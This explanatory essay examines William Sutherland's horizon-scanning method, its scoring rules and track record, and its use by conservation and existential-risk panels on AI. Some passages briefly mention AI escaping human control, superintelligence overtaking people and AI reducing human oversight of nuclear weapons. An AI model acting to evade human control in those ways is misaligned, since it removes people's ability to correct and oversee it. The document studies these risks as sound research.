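# William J. Sutherland's horizon-scanning method and its use on AI risk

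## How a Sutherland horizon scan works and how well it has done

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for threats and opportunities that few people in a field have noticed but that could matter later. William J. Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has led a scan every year since 2009, each producing a published list of 15 emerging issues for biodiversity conservation. He has also organised related exercises to choose research questions. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues*, by Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, describes one from 2006 in which 654 people helped to produce 1,003 questions about ecology in the UK. A workshop then cut these to the 100 that policymakers most wanted answered. Researchers have since applied the scanning procedure to Antarctic science, invasive species and bioengineering. The Centre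 for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies global risks of serious harm to humanity, including those from AI, has used versions of it since 2017.

The annual scans began after biofuel policies took conservationists by surprise. In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed how these policies might harm the environment, and the harm became apparent only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon recall thinking that the field could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking.

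Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish two kinds of scan. An "exploratory" scan looks for the first signals of new issues, such as an early scientific paper on an unfamiliar technology. "Issue-centred" scanning starts from issues already on a list and gathers further signals to check whether each is emerging. Sutherland's annual scans are exploratory and end with a list of issues, leaving others to decide which deserve action.

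### The Delphi method and Sutherland's version of it

The procedure descends from the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the late 1940s to collect expert opinion. In a conventional Delphi, panellists answer a questionnaire without knowing who else said what. The director sends back a statistical summary of the answers, and the panellists read it and answer again. The result is usually a forecast. In 1987, for example, the psychologist Frederick Parente asked fifty licensed professionals which of 31 possible developments in cognitive rehabilitation therapy would occur, and when. Finley and Parente (2019) revisited that exercise in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of rank and reputation. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, a review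 of 36 papers that Sutherland co-wrote, counts this reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method, and lists the time it takes and the loss of panellists between rounds among its common limitations.

Sutherland kept the anonymous scoring and the repeated rounds but gave the panel a different job. His panellists propose the issues themselves, instead of estimating answers to a director's questions, and then judge which issues the field has most unwisely ignored. The whole group also meets in person between the two rounds of scoring to debate each issue, although only the organiser knows who proposed it.

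### From long list to fifteen issues

Wintle and her co-authors describe the standard method, and Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014) give figures for one year in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*. About 25 experts normally take part; the scan for 2014 had 20. Over several months they read papers, reports and websites, attend conferences and ask colleagues. Each then emails the facilitator two to five short summaries, which were roughly 200 words each in the 2014 scan. A good candidate is novel, plausible and could affect conservation worldwide. It should also be specific. Sutherland and Ockendon have found that a topic such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic does better than a vague, familiar one that is hard to respond to.

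The scan for 2014 had 20 panellists, but at least 369 people contributed ideas, about 150 of them through the expert commissions of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The resulting long list had 81 issues.

Every panellist then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1000. A score of 1 meant that the issue was either well known or unlikely to have substantial environmental effects, and 1000 meant that it was poorly known and likely to have them. The organisers converted each person's scores to ranks before combining them. Without this step, a panellist who spread scores from 1 to 1000 would outweigh one who stayed between 400 and 600.

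In 2014 the organisers averaged the ranks. They later changed to the median, the middle value, to reduce bias. Suppose five panellists place an issue 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 5th and 71st. The mean rank is 17 and the median is 4, so one hostile judge can no longer sink an issue that everybody else rates highly. (By the same arithmetic, one enthusiast can no longer rescue an issue that everybody else has dismissed.)

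The top-scoring issues form a shortlist about twice as long as the final list, sometimes more. The 2014 shortlist had 43 issues: the 35 with the best mean ranks, four that the organisers had accidentally left out of the first round, and four that panellists thought worth another look. For each issue, two people who had not proposed it then researched it and assessed how likely it was to become prominent. In the standard procedure, each panellist takes about five issues, usually outside their own subject, on the theory that non-specialists have fewer preconceptions and that the specialists will speak up at the meeting anyway.

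The panel met in Cambridge in September 2013 and discussed the issues one at a time. The proposer of an issue could not be among the first three people to discuss it. Afterwards the panellists scored the issues again, independently and confidentially, and the 15 with the best mean ranks appeared in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, in an order that did not reveal their ranks. The proportions have changed little since. For the seventeenth scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 panellists scored 96 issues, discussed 35 and published 15. The scans are also cheap to run. Around the time of the tenth, Sutherland and Ockendon put the total annual budget at £9,000.

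### Breadth, bias and the pull of the familiar

Advocates of the method claim that it covers a wide range of issues and reduces individual bias. The breadth comes almost entirely from the mix of people on the panel and the hundreds they consult at the gathering stage, because the list can only shrink once scoring starts. The later steps guard against bias by keeping submissions anonymous, having non-specialists investigate them, requiring the proposer to stay silent and keeping the second score private.

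There is some evidence that these precautions work. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten Years On*, looked back over a decade of annual scans and found little sign that participants' expertise determined the topics chosen. They did not establish whether a panel drawn from other countries or professions would have produced the same list. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* says that the composition of its group probably influenced which issues it identified, and suggests including farmers' representatives, industry and holders of indigenous knowledge in future rounds. Sutherland and Ockendon admit that they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies, which bears directly on the method's use for AI.

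The workshop changes the result. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used the IDEA protocol, a close relative of Delphi, and published rankings from before and after the discussion. Of the final 20 issues, 11 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation shifted people's views. It probably did, but 38 people took part in the first stages and only 25 came to the workshop, so some of the change in rankings may reflect who attended.

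A more persistent weakness is that panels asked for novel issues drift towards well-known ones, as Wintle and colleagues report from their own experience. Everyone in the room agrees that a familiar issue is important, which makes it easier to defend than an obscure one. Wintle and colleagues recommend strong chairing, a group that accepts the aim of the exercise, and asking each panellist whether they have heard of each issue before. The organisers can then strike out topics that nearly everyone knows. Before discussing each issue in the 2010 workshop, panellists saw the percentage who had heard of it.

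Asking participants whether they have heard of each issue does not guarantee a more novel list. In the 2020 bioengineering scan, an average of 70.5% of participants had already heard of the issues on the shortlist. The panel had this information, yet the average for the final 20 issues was still 69%. The first annual scan also included familiar issues. For *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, Sutherland, Allison and colleagues asked representatives of conservation organisations about that scan's 15 issues. At least 77% already knew of each of five issues, including burying charcoal to store carbon and deliberately moving species to help them escape climate change.

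### What became of the first fifteen

The best evidence on accuracy concerns that first scan, from 2009. Ten years later, Sutherland and several colleagues wrote a short review of what had happened to each issue, tracked how often scientific papers and news media had mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored its change in importance by a Delphi-style vote.

| Outcome after ten years | Issues (of 15) |
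|---|---|
| Major growth in importance | 5 |
| Moderate development | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five successes include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. The panel was right about a third of the time if only the successes count, and about three-quarters of the time if the moderate cases count too. In a blog post, Sutherland and Ockendon say that "almost all" the issues had increased in importance, which is more favourable than the review's count.

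Both fractions need some caution, because the people who ran the scan also graded it and there is no baseline. Many environmental topics attract more papers and news over ten years whether or not a panel has picked them. A useful baseline would be the issues that the same panel considered and rejected in 2009. If a third of those had also grown into major concerns, the scoring would have added nothing.

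The survey of conservation organisations helps show whether the panel was ahead of its own field. In 2010, 77% of the representatives asked had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of using mobile phones as environmental sensors. Most respondents were senior scientists or managers, who could be expected to know their field. But the survey covered only twelve organisations, most of them British, so a single answer moves the result by about eight percentage points. Obscurity alone is also a poor guide to whether an issue will become important. The least-known issue, a change in the bacteria that remove nitrogen from sediments, was familiar to only 15% of respondents and is one of those that came to little.

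When the researchers repeated the survey in 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had risen. The share of organisations working on a topic had risen for nine and fallen for six. No one knows how much of this the scan caused, because microplastics, for example, would have received press coverage without it.

Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-term Delphi in the health sector whose predictions were accurate on 14 of 18 issues. This supports the idea that structured panels can predict some future developments. It is weaker evidence for Sutherland's procedure, because forecasting developments in one's own profession is easier than finding issues the profession has overlooked.

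### The issues nobody listed

All these reviews count how many entries on a published list came true, so they can expose false alarms but cannot show how many important developments the panel failed to list. That would take an independent inventory of everything that emerged in the following decade, with some rule for deciding what counts as one issue. A panel could score 15 out of 15 and still have missed the largest change of its time. In the 2014 scan, Sutherland and colleagues suggested that a fall in the proportion of emerging issues that go unidentified could be another measure of success. Wintle and her co-authors later listed missed issues as work still to be done. In the University of Cambridge's *The crystal ball of conservation*, Sutherland acknowledges, "We can't hope to spot all potential issues."

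A panel can name an issue and still miss part of it. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the South African group's earlier scan (2020) flagged the risk of diseases passing from animals to people, but the group did not consider how such a pandemic would affect conservation. A reviewer could fairly count that entry as a hit or a miss.

Counting hits is also a poor measure if a warning is meant to prevent something. The scan for 2016 raised the threat of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements have since partly averted, so a crude tally would count it as a failed prediction. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), which reports this example, says horizon scanning is meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. Preparedness is harder to measure. The 2014 scan reports that US regulators working on food-safety rules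 learned of the ecological effects of "sterile farming" partly from the 2012 scan, but its evidence includes a personal communication. Wintle and her colleagues concede that nobody has yet tested how effectively scans inform policy.

### Opinion or prediction

The oldest objection concerns the basis of the method. Harold Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies for RAND, the organisation that had invented the technique. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he complained of "aggregate raw opinion presented as systematic prediction". He argued that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's, and that vague questions produced results that could mean several things. Averaging such answers makes them look precise without making them more accurate. Sackman held that the accuracy of the forecasts would remain suspect until researchers tied Delphi questions to outside facts that could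 prove the answers wrong, and he recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi.

In defence of the method, Wintle and her co-authors cite research in which Delphi produced better forecasts and group judgements than ordinary meetings. They attribute the improvement to participants being able to revise their private opinions after hearing other people's reasons. Kemp and colleagues add that where data do not exist, some form of expert judgement is the only option. Sutherland and colleagues instead reject the criticism, stating that horizon scanning was developed to examine possible developments and the responses they might require, not to predict the future.

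The empirical defence of Delphi is stronger than the denial that horizon scans make predictions, though it shows only that Delphi beats an unstructured meeting, which is a low standard. Panellists who score an issue for plausibility and impact are making a forecast, if a loose one, so advocates who say the scans don't predict cannot also claim microplastics as a success. Sackman's test, a check against outside facts, still seems the right one, and the ten-year review is a first attempt to apply it, on a sample of fifteen issues.

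## Sutherland's own scans that took up AI

Sutherland has taken part in three scans that dealt with AI. The annual scan for 2016 included "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, among its 15 issues. In 2024 a separate panel considered only how AI could help conservation. The annual scan for 2026 listed three technologies that depend on AI and reviewed how the superintelligence issue had developed. The lists differ in large part because the annual panels looked for anything that might affect biodiversity, good or bad, while the 2024 panel looked for useful tools.

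### Superintelligence as a conservation issue

*A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*, by Sutherland, Broad and colleagues, describes a typical annual exercise. The 24 panellists consulted 422 people, collected 89 topics and discussed 38 of them in Cambridge in September 2015. They wanted issues that fewer than half of them had known about beforehand. "Artificial Superintelligence" comes first in the published list, but the list groups topics by subject and does not give their ranks.

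Most of the entry concerns ordinary AI. It mentions software that identified butterfly species from photographs with 98% accuracy, systems that detect pests early and others that save energy in buildings, and suggests that AI might one day help to regulate floods. It says that people would direct such systems at first, but that management could become more complicated if AI overtook human intelligence. It reports that some AI experts predicted computers would surpass people in various mental abilities by 2050, including the ability to improve themselves. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it also reports calls to build human values into the software. The entry adds that it was unclear whether environmental concerns had any place in these discussions.

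The panel explained its choice by giving AI as an example of a topic that lies dormant for so long that it seems well known, then emerges suddenly, often in a slightly different form. The concept was decades old, but the technology had matured enough that it might "start to have real-world effects". More than one person proposed it. Bostrom's book had already come out, but the idea was still new to most conservationists, which was all that the panel's test of novelty required.

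The paper picks out six of the 15 issues as potentially beneficial, and superintelligence is not one of them. Outside readers treated the item as a warning. WILDLABS (2016), an online network for conservation technology, counted it among nine potential threats. Ensia's *Top trends conservationists should be paying attention to but aren't* (2015) told readers that if machines became smarter than humans, "all bets are off" for ecosystems or anything else. The panel was more reserved, writing of substantial effects that nobody yet anticipated without suggesting how a superintelligent system might harm or help wildlife. The entry was weak by the organisers' own standard, which favours specific issues over broad ones, and a conservation charity would have struggled to act on it.

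### A panel looking for useful applications

The 2024 scan had a narrower subject and more technical expertise. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues describe its panel of 27 in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*. It had 18 conservation scientists and nine computer scientists and AI specialists. The organisers first circulated a summary of recent advances in AI and conservation's needs, so that each group could follow the other. Each panellist then submitted two to eight ideas for using AI in conservation, which produced a long list of 104.

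The panellists scored the ideas privately and the organisers ordered them by median rank, as usual. Each score combined an idea's potential impact on conservation with its likelihood of being realised. Novelty, which is central to the annual scans, was not a criterion, so the exercise was closer to ranking promising projects than to searching for overlooked issues.

Anyone who scores 104 summaries in one go will probably pay less attention towards the end. To keep this fatigue from always affecting the same ideas, the organisers randomly gave each panellist one of three lists, each in a different order. They took the top 30 ideas forward and combined two pairs that overlapped, leaving a shortlist of 28.

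Twenty-five panellists took part in the workshop, 13 in person and 12 online. They discussed each idea for ten minutes and then scored it again. The organisers split the meeting into three sessions to suit different time zones, and some online participants scored only part of the list. The ranks they gave needed adjusting, because coming first out of 13 ideas means less than coming first out of 28.

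For each of these panellists, the organisers divided the total number of ideas by one more than the number scored, then multiplied the person's ranks by the result. Suppose someone scored 13 of the 28 ideas. The multiplier is 28 ÷ 14, or 2, so that person's first choice counts as 2nd, the second as 4th and the last as 26th. The gaps leave room for the 15 unscored ideas, some of which might have ranked higher. Those ideas stay blank for that person.

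This adjustment assumes that the missing ideas would have been spread evenly through the panellist's ranking, which is doubtful when each session covers different themes. A panellist who missed the last session missed the ideas on modelling and data. If those were the strongest, that panellist's favourite audio project would rank too high. The effect was probably small, since attendance fell only from 25 in the first two sessions to 24 in the third.

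The panel published 21 ideas after merging two related ones and keeping both that tied for 20th place. They include finding unknown species in photographs, listening for whales through undersea telecommunication cables, monitoring the online wildlife trade and using language models to advise conservation managers.

### What happened to the harms

The panel also considered harms, although none of the 21 is one. The lead author grouped the long list under 13 headings, including "negative consequences". The panel spent part of the second session discussing harms, and the article covers them in about a page. One is "AI colonialism", in which people in richer countries train models on data from poorer ones and then send back instructions on how to manage land. Another is the loss of field skills as conservationists switch to AI. Poachers could use tracking tools to find the animals the tools are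 meant to protect, and companies could corrupt satellite data to exaggerate their restoration work and earn more from carbon credits.

The guiding question made this outcome very likely. The organisers asked for ways to use AI, and a panellist scoring for the chance of "coming to fruition" is thinking about projects. Asking for applications is legitimate, and the article states openly that the organisers did so. But it presents benefits that survived two rounds of scoring alongside harms in no order of importance, so readers cannot tell whether the panel worried more about poachers or about lost skills. Citing the 21 ideas as the experts' overall view of AI in conservation would be a misuse of them.

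Critics soon discussed these harms. Anil Madhavapeddy's *Technology needs to unite conservation, not divide it* (2025), a blog post by one of the panellists, quotes a letter from Katie Murray and colleagues. They argued that ecologists should be more than labellers of training data and that researchers in the Global South should get help to develop AI themselves. Replying for the panel in *Conservation changed but not divided*, Reynolds, Beery and colleagues (2025) agreed. They acknowledged the risk of division and recommended open-source tools and designs that involve local conservationists. Madhavapeddy himself also complained that AI projects were finding money more easily and that conventional conservation was suffering as a result, even though it supplies the data the models need. The panel had discussed that harm less than a year earlier. His evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that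 the panel should have ranked at least one of the harms it left unranked.

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, written by 14 experts, looked more broadly, for any issue likely to emerge in the next five to ten years. Members of the group explain in Stuff's *AI in nature conservation* (2026) that AI made their top ten as both an opportunity and a risk. The broader question may be why both sides appeared, but the two panels also differed in other ways.

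### Three AI issues for 2026

The panel for *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* scored issues on novelty and potential impact. Three of its 15 issues involve AI:

- Tiny machine learning, or TinyML, runs small AI models on cheap, low-power chips that need no internet connection. A sensor in a remote forest could recognise a species or a poacher by itself. But the device may not have room to store the raw recordings, so researchers could not check or reanalyse them later.
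- Optical AI chips process information with light instead of electricity. They could cut the energy and water that data centres use, although cheaper computing might encourage so much extra use that the total environmental damage grows.
- Digital twins are computer simulations of real systems, fed with data from those systems. One example, from the chip company NVIDIA, simulates the global climate at a resolution of one kilometre. The panel worried about the power such models consume, and that people who rely on them might neglect field observations.

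Digital twins were also among the 21 ideas from 2024. That entry describes how a simulated ecosystem could predict the results of conservation measures and mentions no drawbacks. The 2026 entry has "complex trade-offs" in its title, and about half of its text is about them. Four people, including Sutherland, sat on both panels. The 2026 entry covers more than ecosystems, but the change of question probably explains much of the change in tone.

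None of the three issues concerns AI that escapes human control or exceeds human ability. The novelty rule may explain this. In the 2026 scan, the organisers identified three issues as too well known because more than 55% of the panel had heard of them, and the panel left out recent cuts to conservation funding because they were already happening and widely discussed. Superintelligence would probably also have been too well known by 2025. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to apply the method to AI risk, because an exploratory scan excludes a danger once it is widely known, even if no one has dealt with it. Issue-centred scanning is meant for tracking known dangers.

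The organisers also discovered that contributors had used generative AI to prepare two of the submitted issues. The panel gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. Two cases are too few to judge whether AI can spot emerging issues, and the extra scrutiny meant these two were not assessed in the same way as the others.

The 2026 article also reviews six of the issues from 2016, and its summary says that artificial superintelligence "has undergone a rapid development". Its evidence is about AI in general, which conservationists now use to identify species, process images and sound, and make maps. The article warns that money may go to large organisations able to do research remotely, to the detriment of local knowledge and field skills. It notes that the 2016 panel asked how environmental considerations were being addressed, but does not answer the question. The 2016 panel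 deserves credit for foreseeing that AI would soon matter to conservation, but the review does not examine the panel's more distinctive concern about what would happen to nature if machines overtook people.

### Does the method lose unlikely catastrophes?

Some of the most serious AI risks are events that many experts consider improbable, and a panel that ranks issues by a combined score could easily discard them. In the 2024 scan, each panellist weighed impact and likelihood subjectively and gave a single score, from which the two judgements cannot be recovered. A panellist who multiplied the two would score a 1% chance of a disaster the same as a certain harm one-hundredth as bad. Another might give a low score to anything that seemed far-fetched, however severe.

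Taking the median can remove more. In this invented example, five experts rank two issues from a shortlist of 28:

| | Ranks from five experts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Issue B | 1, 1, 20, 25, 28 | 20 | 15 |

Issue A would easily make a final list of 15. Issue B would probably miss it, although two of the five experts ranked it first. B does better on the mean, but A is still well ahead. The median ignores how highly B's supporters ranked it, since it would still be 20 if both had put B 19th.

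Dropping B might be correct, since the three sceptics may know why the danger is unreal. But if the two supporters are the only panellists who understand the technology, the panel has discarded its best information. This is an inference from the scoring rule and does not show how often real panels have lost issues this way.

Wintle and colleagues note that combined scores can hide differences of opinion. They suggest calculating Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 when panellists' rankings show no agreement to 1 when they are identical. This would reveal a divided panel, but W measures overall agreement across all the issues, so to find an issue like B, the organisers would have to look at the spread of ranks for each issue.

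In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire criticize horizon scanning in general, not Sutherland's scoring in particular. They argue that people sifting weak evidence tend to keep what supports their beliefs and discard the rest. Some possible futures also leave no evidence in the present. They propose writing a range of scenarios first, then looking for the early signs each would produce. This could help a panel take an extreme outcome seriously before there is much evidence for it, but only if someone thinks of the scenario.

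The strongest evidence against the criticism is that superintelligence made the list for 2016, when the organisers were already using median ranks. The 2026 panel chose another extreme risk, mirror life, which would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such cells might evade immune systems and existing drugs, but no one knows whether they can be made. The annual scoring helps issues like these because obscure issues score higher, and the 2026 criteria did not include likelihood. The criticism therefore applies better to the 2024 scan than to the annual ones.

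Two successes do not settle the matter, because the published articles do not describe most of the issues that the panels rejected. Both entries also paired the extreme possibility with something more ordinary. The superintelligence entry opened with butterfly identification and energy-saving buildings, and the mirror-life entry also covered mirror molecules that chemists can already make and might become useful medicines. A panellist who doubted the catastrophe could still have given either entry a high score. A catastrophic issue with no everyday side might do worse.

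The organisers have ways to keep an issue that ranks too low in the first round. In the 2026 scan, panellists could argue for keeping one that ranked below 37th if they thought it significant enough. This only gave the issue a place in the discussion, after which it was judged by its median score again.

A more reliable safeguard is to list wild cards separately. These are events whose consequences would be so severe that they deserve attention even if they are improbable or the evidence is thin. Wintle and colleagues describe flagging them in computer-assisted scans, but none of the three scans that dealt with AI reports doing so. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (2023) points out that although any particular wild card is improbable, wild cards as a class happen more often than people realise. Its examples include the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19. If a panel dismissed 20 independent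 events, each with a 2% chance of happening in the next decade, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one happening.

Separate scores for likelihood and impact would also make wild cards easy to find. In their paper on collaborative review, Sutherland and colleagues mention a 2008 exercise of his that assessed likelihood, opportunity and threat separately. Three scores for each of the 88 issues in the 2026 scan would have meant 264 judgements per panellist in the first round alone, and the organisers were already worried about fatigue. It would be less work to let each panellist nominate one or two wild cards and to publish the nominations beside the ranked list.

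## How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk adapted the method

CSER learned the method from people who were already using it. Bonnie Wintle, who later co-wrote the guide to the standard procedure, was a CSER researcher when she and Sutherland applied the method to bioengineering in 2017. Both also worked on *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), which sorts catastrophes by the vital system they would damage, how the damage would spread worldwide, and why people might fail to stop it. One of its example scenarios is weaponised AI, and much of CSER's later research uses its framework. CSER's horizon scans, however, have mostly been about biology.

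### Two scans of bioengineering

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes the first of these scans. Wintle and her colleagues wanted issues that could affect the whole world and that few people outside the field knew about. The 27 participants came from the UK and the US and worked in universities, industry, security and policy. Each submitted two to five issues, and the organisers merged duplicates to make a long list of 70. The panel discussed 34 of them in Cambridge in November 2016 and published 20. The procedure closely follows the annual conservation scans, and Wintle and her co-authors credit it to Sutherland.

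The organisers took unusual care over how broad each issue should be. A broad topic like "regulation of bioengineering" tends to score higher than a specific one because it contains many smaller issues, but it is too vague to help anyone make a decision. The organisers therefore sent round one example at five levels of detail. The broadest was dual-use research, which people can use for good or harm. The narrowest was a single symposium about a pause in "gain-of-function" research, which gives microbes new abilities. The organisers asked for issues about as broad as the middle level, which was the changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments.

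The scoring also differed from that of the annual scans, which convert each panellist's scores to ranks. Wintle and colleagues converted them to Z scores instead. A Z score is the panellist's score for an issue minus that person's average score, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the person's scores vary. If a panellist gives three issues 900, 500 and 400, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, which don't show how far ahead the first issue is. Their Z scores are about 1.4, −0.5 and −0.9, which preserve the large gap between the first issue and the other two.

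This gives a passionate minority more influence than median ranks do. A panellist could exploit it, though there is no sign that anyone did. Giving one of the 70 issues 1000 and all the others 1 would produce a Z score of about 8.3 for the favourite, compared with about 1.7 for the favourite of someone who spread their scores evenly.

After the second round of scoring, the group merged one issue into another, which made room for the issue ranked 21st. They also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they decided fell outside biological engineering, with a slightly lower-ranked issue.

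For the 2020 scan, Kemp and colleagues recruited 38 participants from 13 countries on six continents. They began with 83 issues, took 41 to the workshop and published 20. The results differed substantially from those of the 2017 scan. Kemp and colleagues give four likely reasons: a more diverse panel, better methods, a broader definition of bioengineering and three years of new research. Since all four changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the more diverse panel.

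Two of the 20 issues involve AI. One is the design of proteins to perform a chosen function, which the panel expected to become most relevant within five years. Machine learning had greatly improved predictions of a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and the panel thought this could lead to new industrial catalysts and medical treatments. It could also help someone make agents deadlier or more selective than existing ones. The other issue, which the panel placed five to ten years away, is the use of machine learning, cloud computing and blockchain on human genetic data, and the consequences for privacy. Both entries are about AI making an existing biological technology more powerful, not about AI systems getting out of control.

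### What IDEA changes

Kemp and colleagues call their procedure the IDEA protocol, which researchers, some of them specialists in existential risk, developed as an alternative to Delphi. The letters stand for its four steps, which work as follows in a horizon scan:

1. Investigate. Panellists gather evidence about the shortlisted issues, as they do in the annual scans.
2. Discuss. The panel meets and argues openly about each issue.
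3. Estimate. Each person then gives a final score in private.
4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines the scores, sometimes with more input from the group.

A conventional Delphi, as CSER describes it, aims for the panel to converge on a better judgement. Between rounds, panellists receive a summary that includes everyone's reasons, and anyone whose answer is extreme has to justify it. Because only extreme answers need justifying, an outlier can avoid having to explain by moving towards the middle. Under IDEA, panellists defend their views to each other directly and don't have to change them.

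IDEA differs much less from Sutherland's own procedure. Kemp and colleagues say that the 2017 scan used IDEA, whereas Wintle and colleagues, reporting the scan at the time, said that they had followed Sutherland's method and that it shared features with Delphi. Both descriptions are fair, because Sutherland's panels already argued in person, scored in private and had no obligation to agree. CSER applied the method to new subjects and adjusted the scoring, but it was still Sutherland's procedure, even when described as IDEA.

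Researchers can also use IDEA to estimate probabilities. CSER generally avoids this in its scans and asks for numbers only to indicate when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs more research.

### CSER's work on AI

CSER names seven scans in which its researchers took part, as organisers or panellists. Five concern biology or public health, including a World Health Organization scan of dual-use research and an exercise that produced 80 questions for UK biological security. The other two are the annual conservation scans for 2016 and 2017. None of the seven is devoted to AI, although the 2016 conservation scan listed artificial superintelligence. CSER does not say whether its researchers were involved in that entry.

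CSER says that horizon scanning influenced two of its reports related to AI. One, from 2018, is about the malicious use of AI. The other is about "epistemic security", a society's ability to reach decisions based on reliable information. CSER's researchers believe political polarisation and new technologies are undermining this ability. CSER does not specify which horizon-scanning techniques it used for either report.

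CSER's evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, lists the centre's methods for studying the future and matches each to a type of problem. It recommends scans based on IDEA for systems essential to survival, such as critical ecosystems. For the misuse of AI and for near-term biotechnology, the centre uses what it calls expert elicitation, with a deliberately varied group of experts and a "red team", a group whose job is to think like an opponent. The red team is meant to make the scenarios more varied and inventive.

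The work on AI misuse therefore shares one important step with a Sutherland scan, gathering ideas from people in different fields. The evidence contains no mention of a long list, private scoring or a second vote. The epistemic security report is harder to classify, because CSER describes it only as part of its wider work with participatory methods. It would be wrong to cite either report as a horizon scan.

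A red team is a sensible choice for misuse, where the danger comes from people who are themselves looking for weaknesses. Their plans may not appear in any journal, whereas a conservation panel can learn about an emerging disease by reading. But inventing scenarios doesn't show which deserve the most attention. A scored shortlist would at least record which ones a group of experts considered most urgent.

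### The 2024 scan of global catastrophic risks

The closest thing to a Sutherland scan of AI risk is part of a broader exercise, *A Horizon Scan of Global Catastrophic Risks*, by Dal Prá and colleagues. Florian Jehn, a researcher on the panel, describes it in *What could go wrong?* (2025). The panel's 32 scientists first submitted global issues they thought were "flying under the radar". They collected 96 issues and reduced them to the 15 that most of the panel considered most important.

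The paper's 29 authors include Luke Kemp, who led CSER's 2020 scan, and Sutherland, who is listed last. The exercise has the main features of Sutherland's method, since the panellists supplied the issues, looked for neglected ones and cut a long list to a short one. Jehn does not explain the scoring. CSER does not include the exercise among its own scans, so it is best seen as the work of a wider group with links to the centre.

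The 15 issues fall into roughly four groups:

| Subject | Issues |
|---|---|
| Weapons | AI in nuclear weapons systems; AI in bioengineering arms races; autonomous weapons |
| Information and government | Loss of shared truth because of generative AI; declining ability to base decisions on accurate information; surveillance states; governments losing the capacity to act |
| Climate and environment | Mass displacement; extreme heat; weakening of the ocean carbon sink; political radicalisation caused by ecological damage; sudden warming if solar geoengineering stopped |
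| Food, trade and infrastructure | Cascading failures in the food system; destruction of key trade hubs; collisions between satellites |

Four of the issues are directly about AI. The panel worried that AI in nuclear weapons systems would speed up decisions, reduce human oversight and give hackers a way to cause an accidental launch. Autonomous weapons could blur the line between war and peace and so lead to unintended escalation. The entry on bioengineering returns to the 2020 panel's concern about proteins: AI lets more people design proteins and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), which raises the risk of accidents and attacks.

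The last of the four, the loss of shared truth, overlaps heavily with the entry on accurate information, which also lists easily produced disinformation as a cause. The 2017 bioengineering panel merged issues that were this similar. Merging these two would have freed a place for another issue.

AI that escapes human control is missing from the list, but this does not mean that the panel thought it unimportant. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, describe the scan as a search for "currently underexplored risks", and their own survey of the field found that AI gets more attention than almost any other subject. The list also omits natural pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and the panel is unlikely to have considered pandemics a minor risk.

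Exercises designed to answer other questions have produced different results. Jehn reports that Tähtinen and colleagues set out to list every crisis a society might face, using 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts. Their list of 153 crises includes uncontrolled AI. Jehn also cites Sepasspour's review of 31 books and seven reports, in which AI is one of the eight most frequently mentioned catastrophic risks.

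Climate change is just as well known as uncontrolled AI, yet several of its effects made the list because panellists proposed specific ones that get too little attention. Someone could have done the same for uncontrolled AI, for example by proposing a particular way in which companies might lose track of what their systems are doing. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps the idea was among the 81 that the panel rejected. The published list of 15 doesn't show which happened, so it is weak evidence either way about the panel's view of uncontrolled AI.

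### The pressure to agree

Critics often say that expert panels make their members seem to agree more than they do. A panel can publish an average that hides a dispute, or its meetings can make people reluctant to dissent.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out a problem with averages that applies directly to AI. Suppose a survey asks experts how likely superintelligence is, and how likely it would be to cause human extinction if it arrived. Multiplying the two median answers can give a very different result from the median of the experts' own overall estimates. These figures are invented:

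| | Superintelligence arrives | It causes extinction if it arrives | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Expert B | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Expert C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 4% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 25%, about six times the median overall risk. The 4% is also misleading because A and B reach it for opposite reasons and would probably want different policies.

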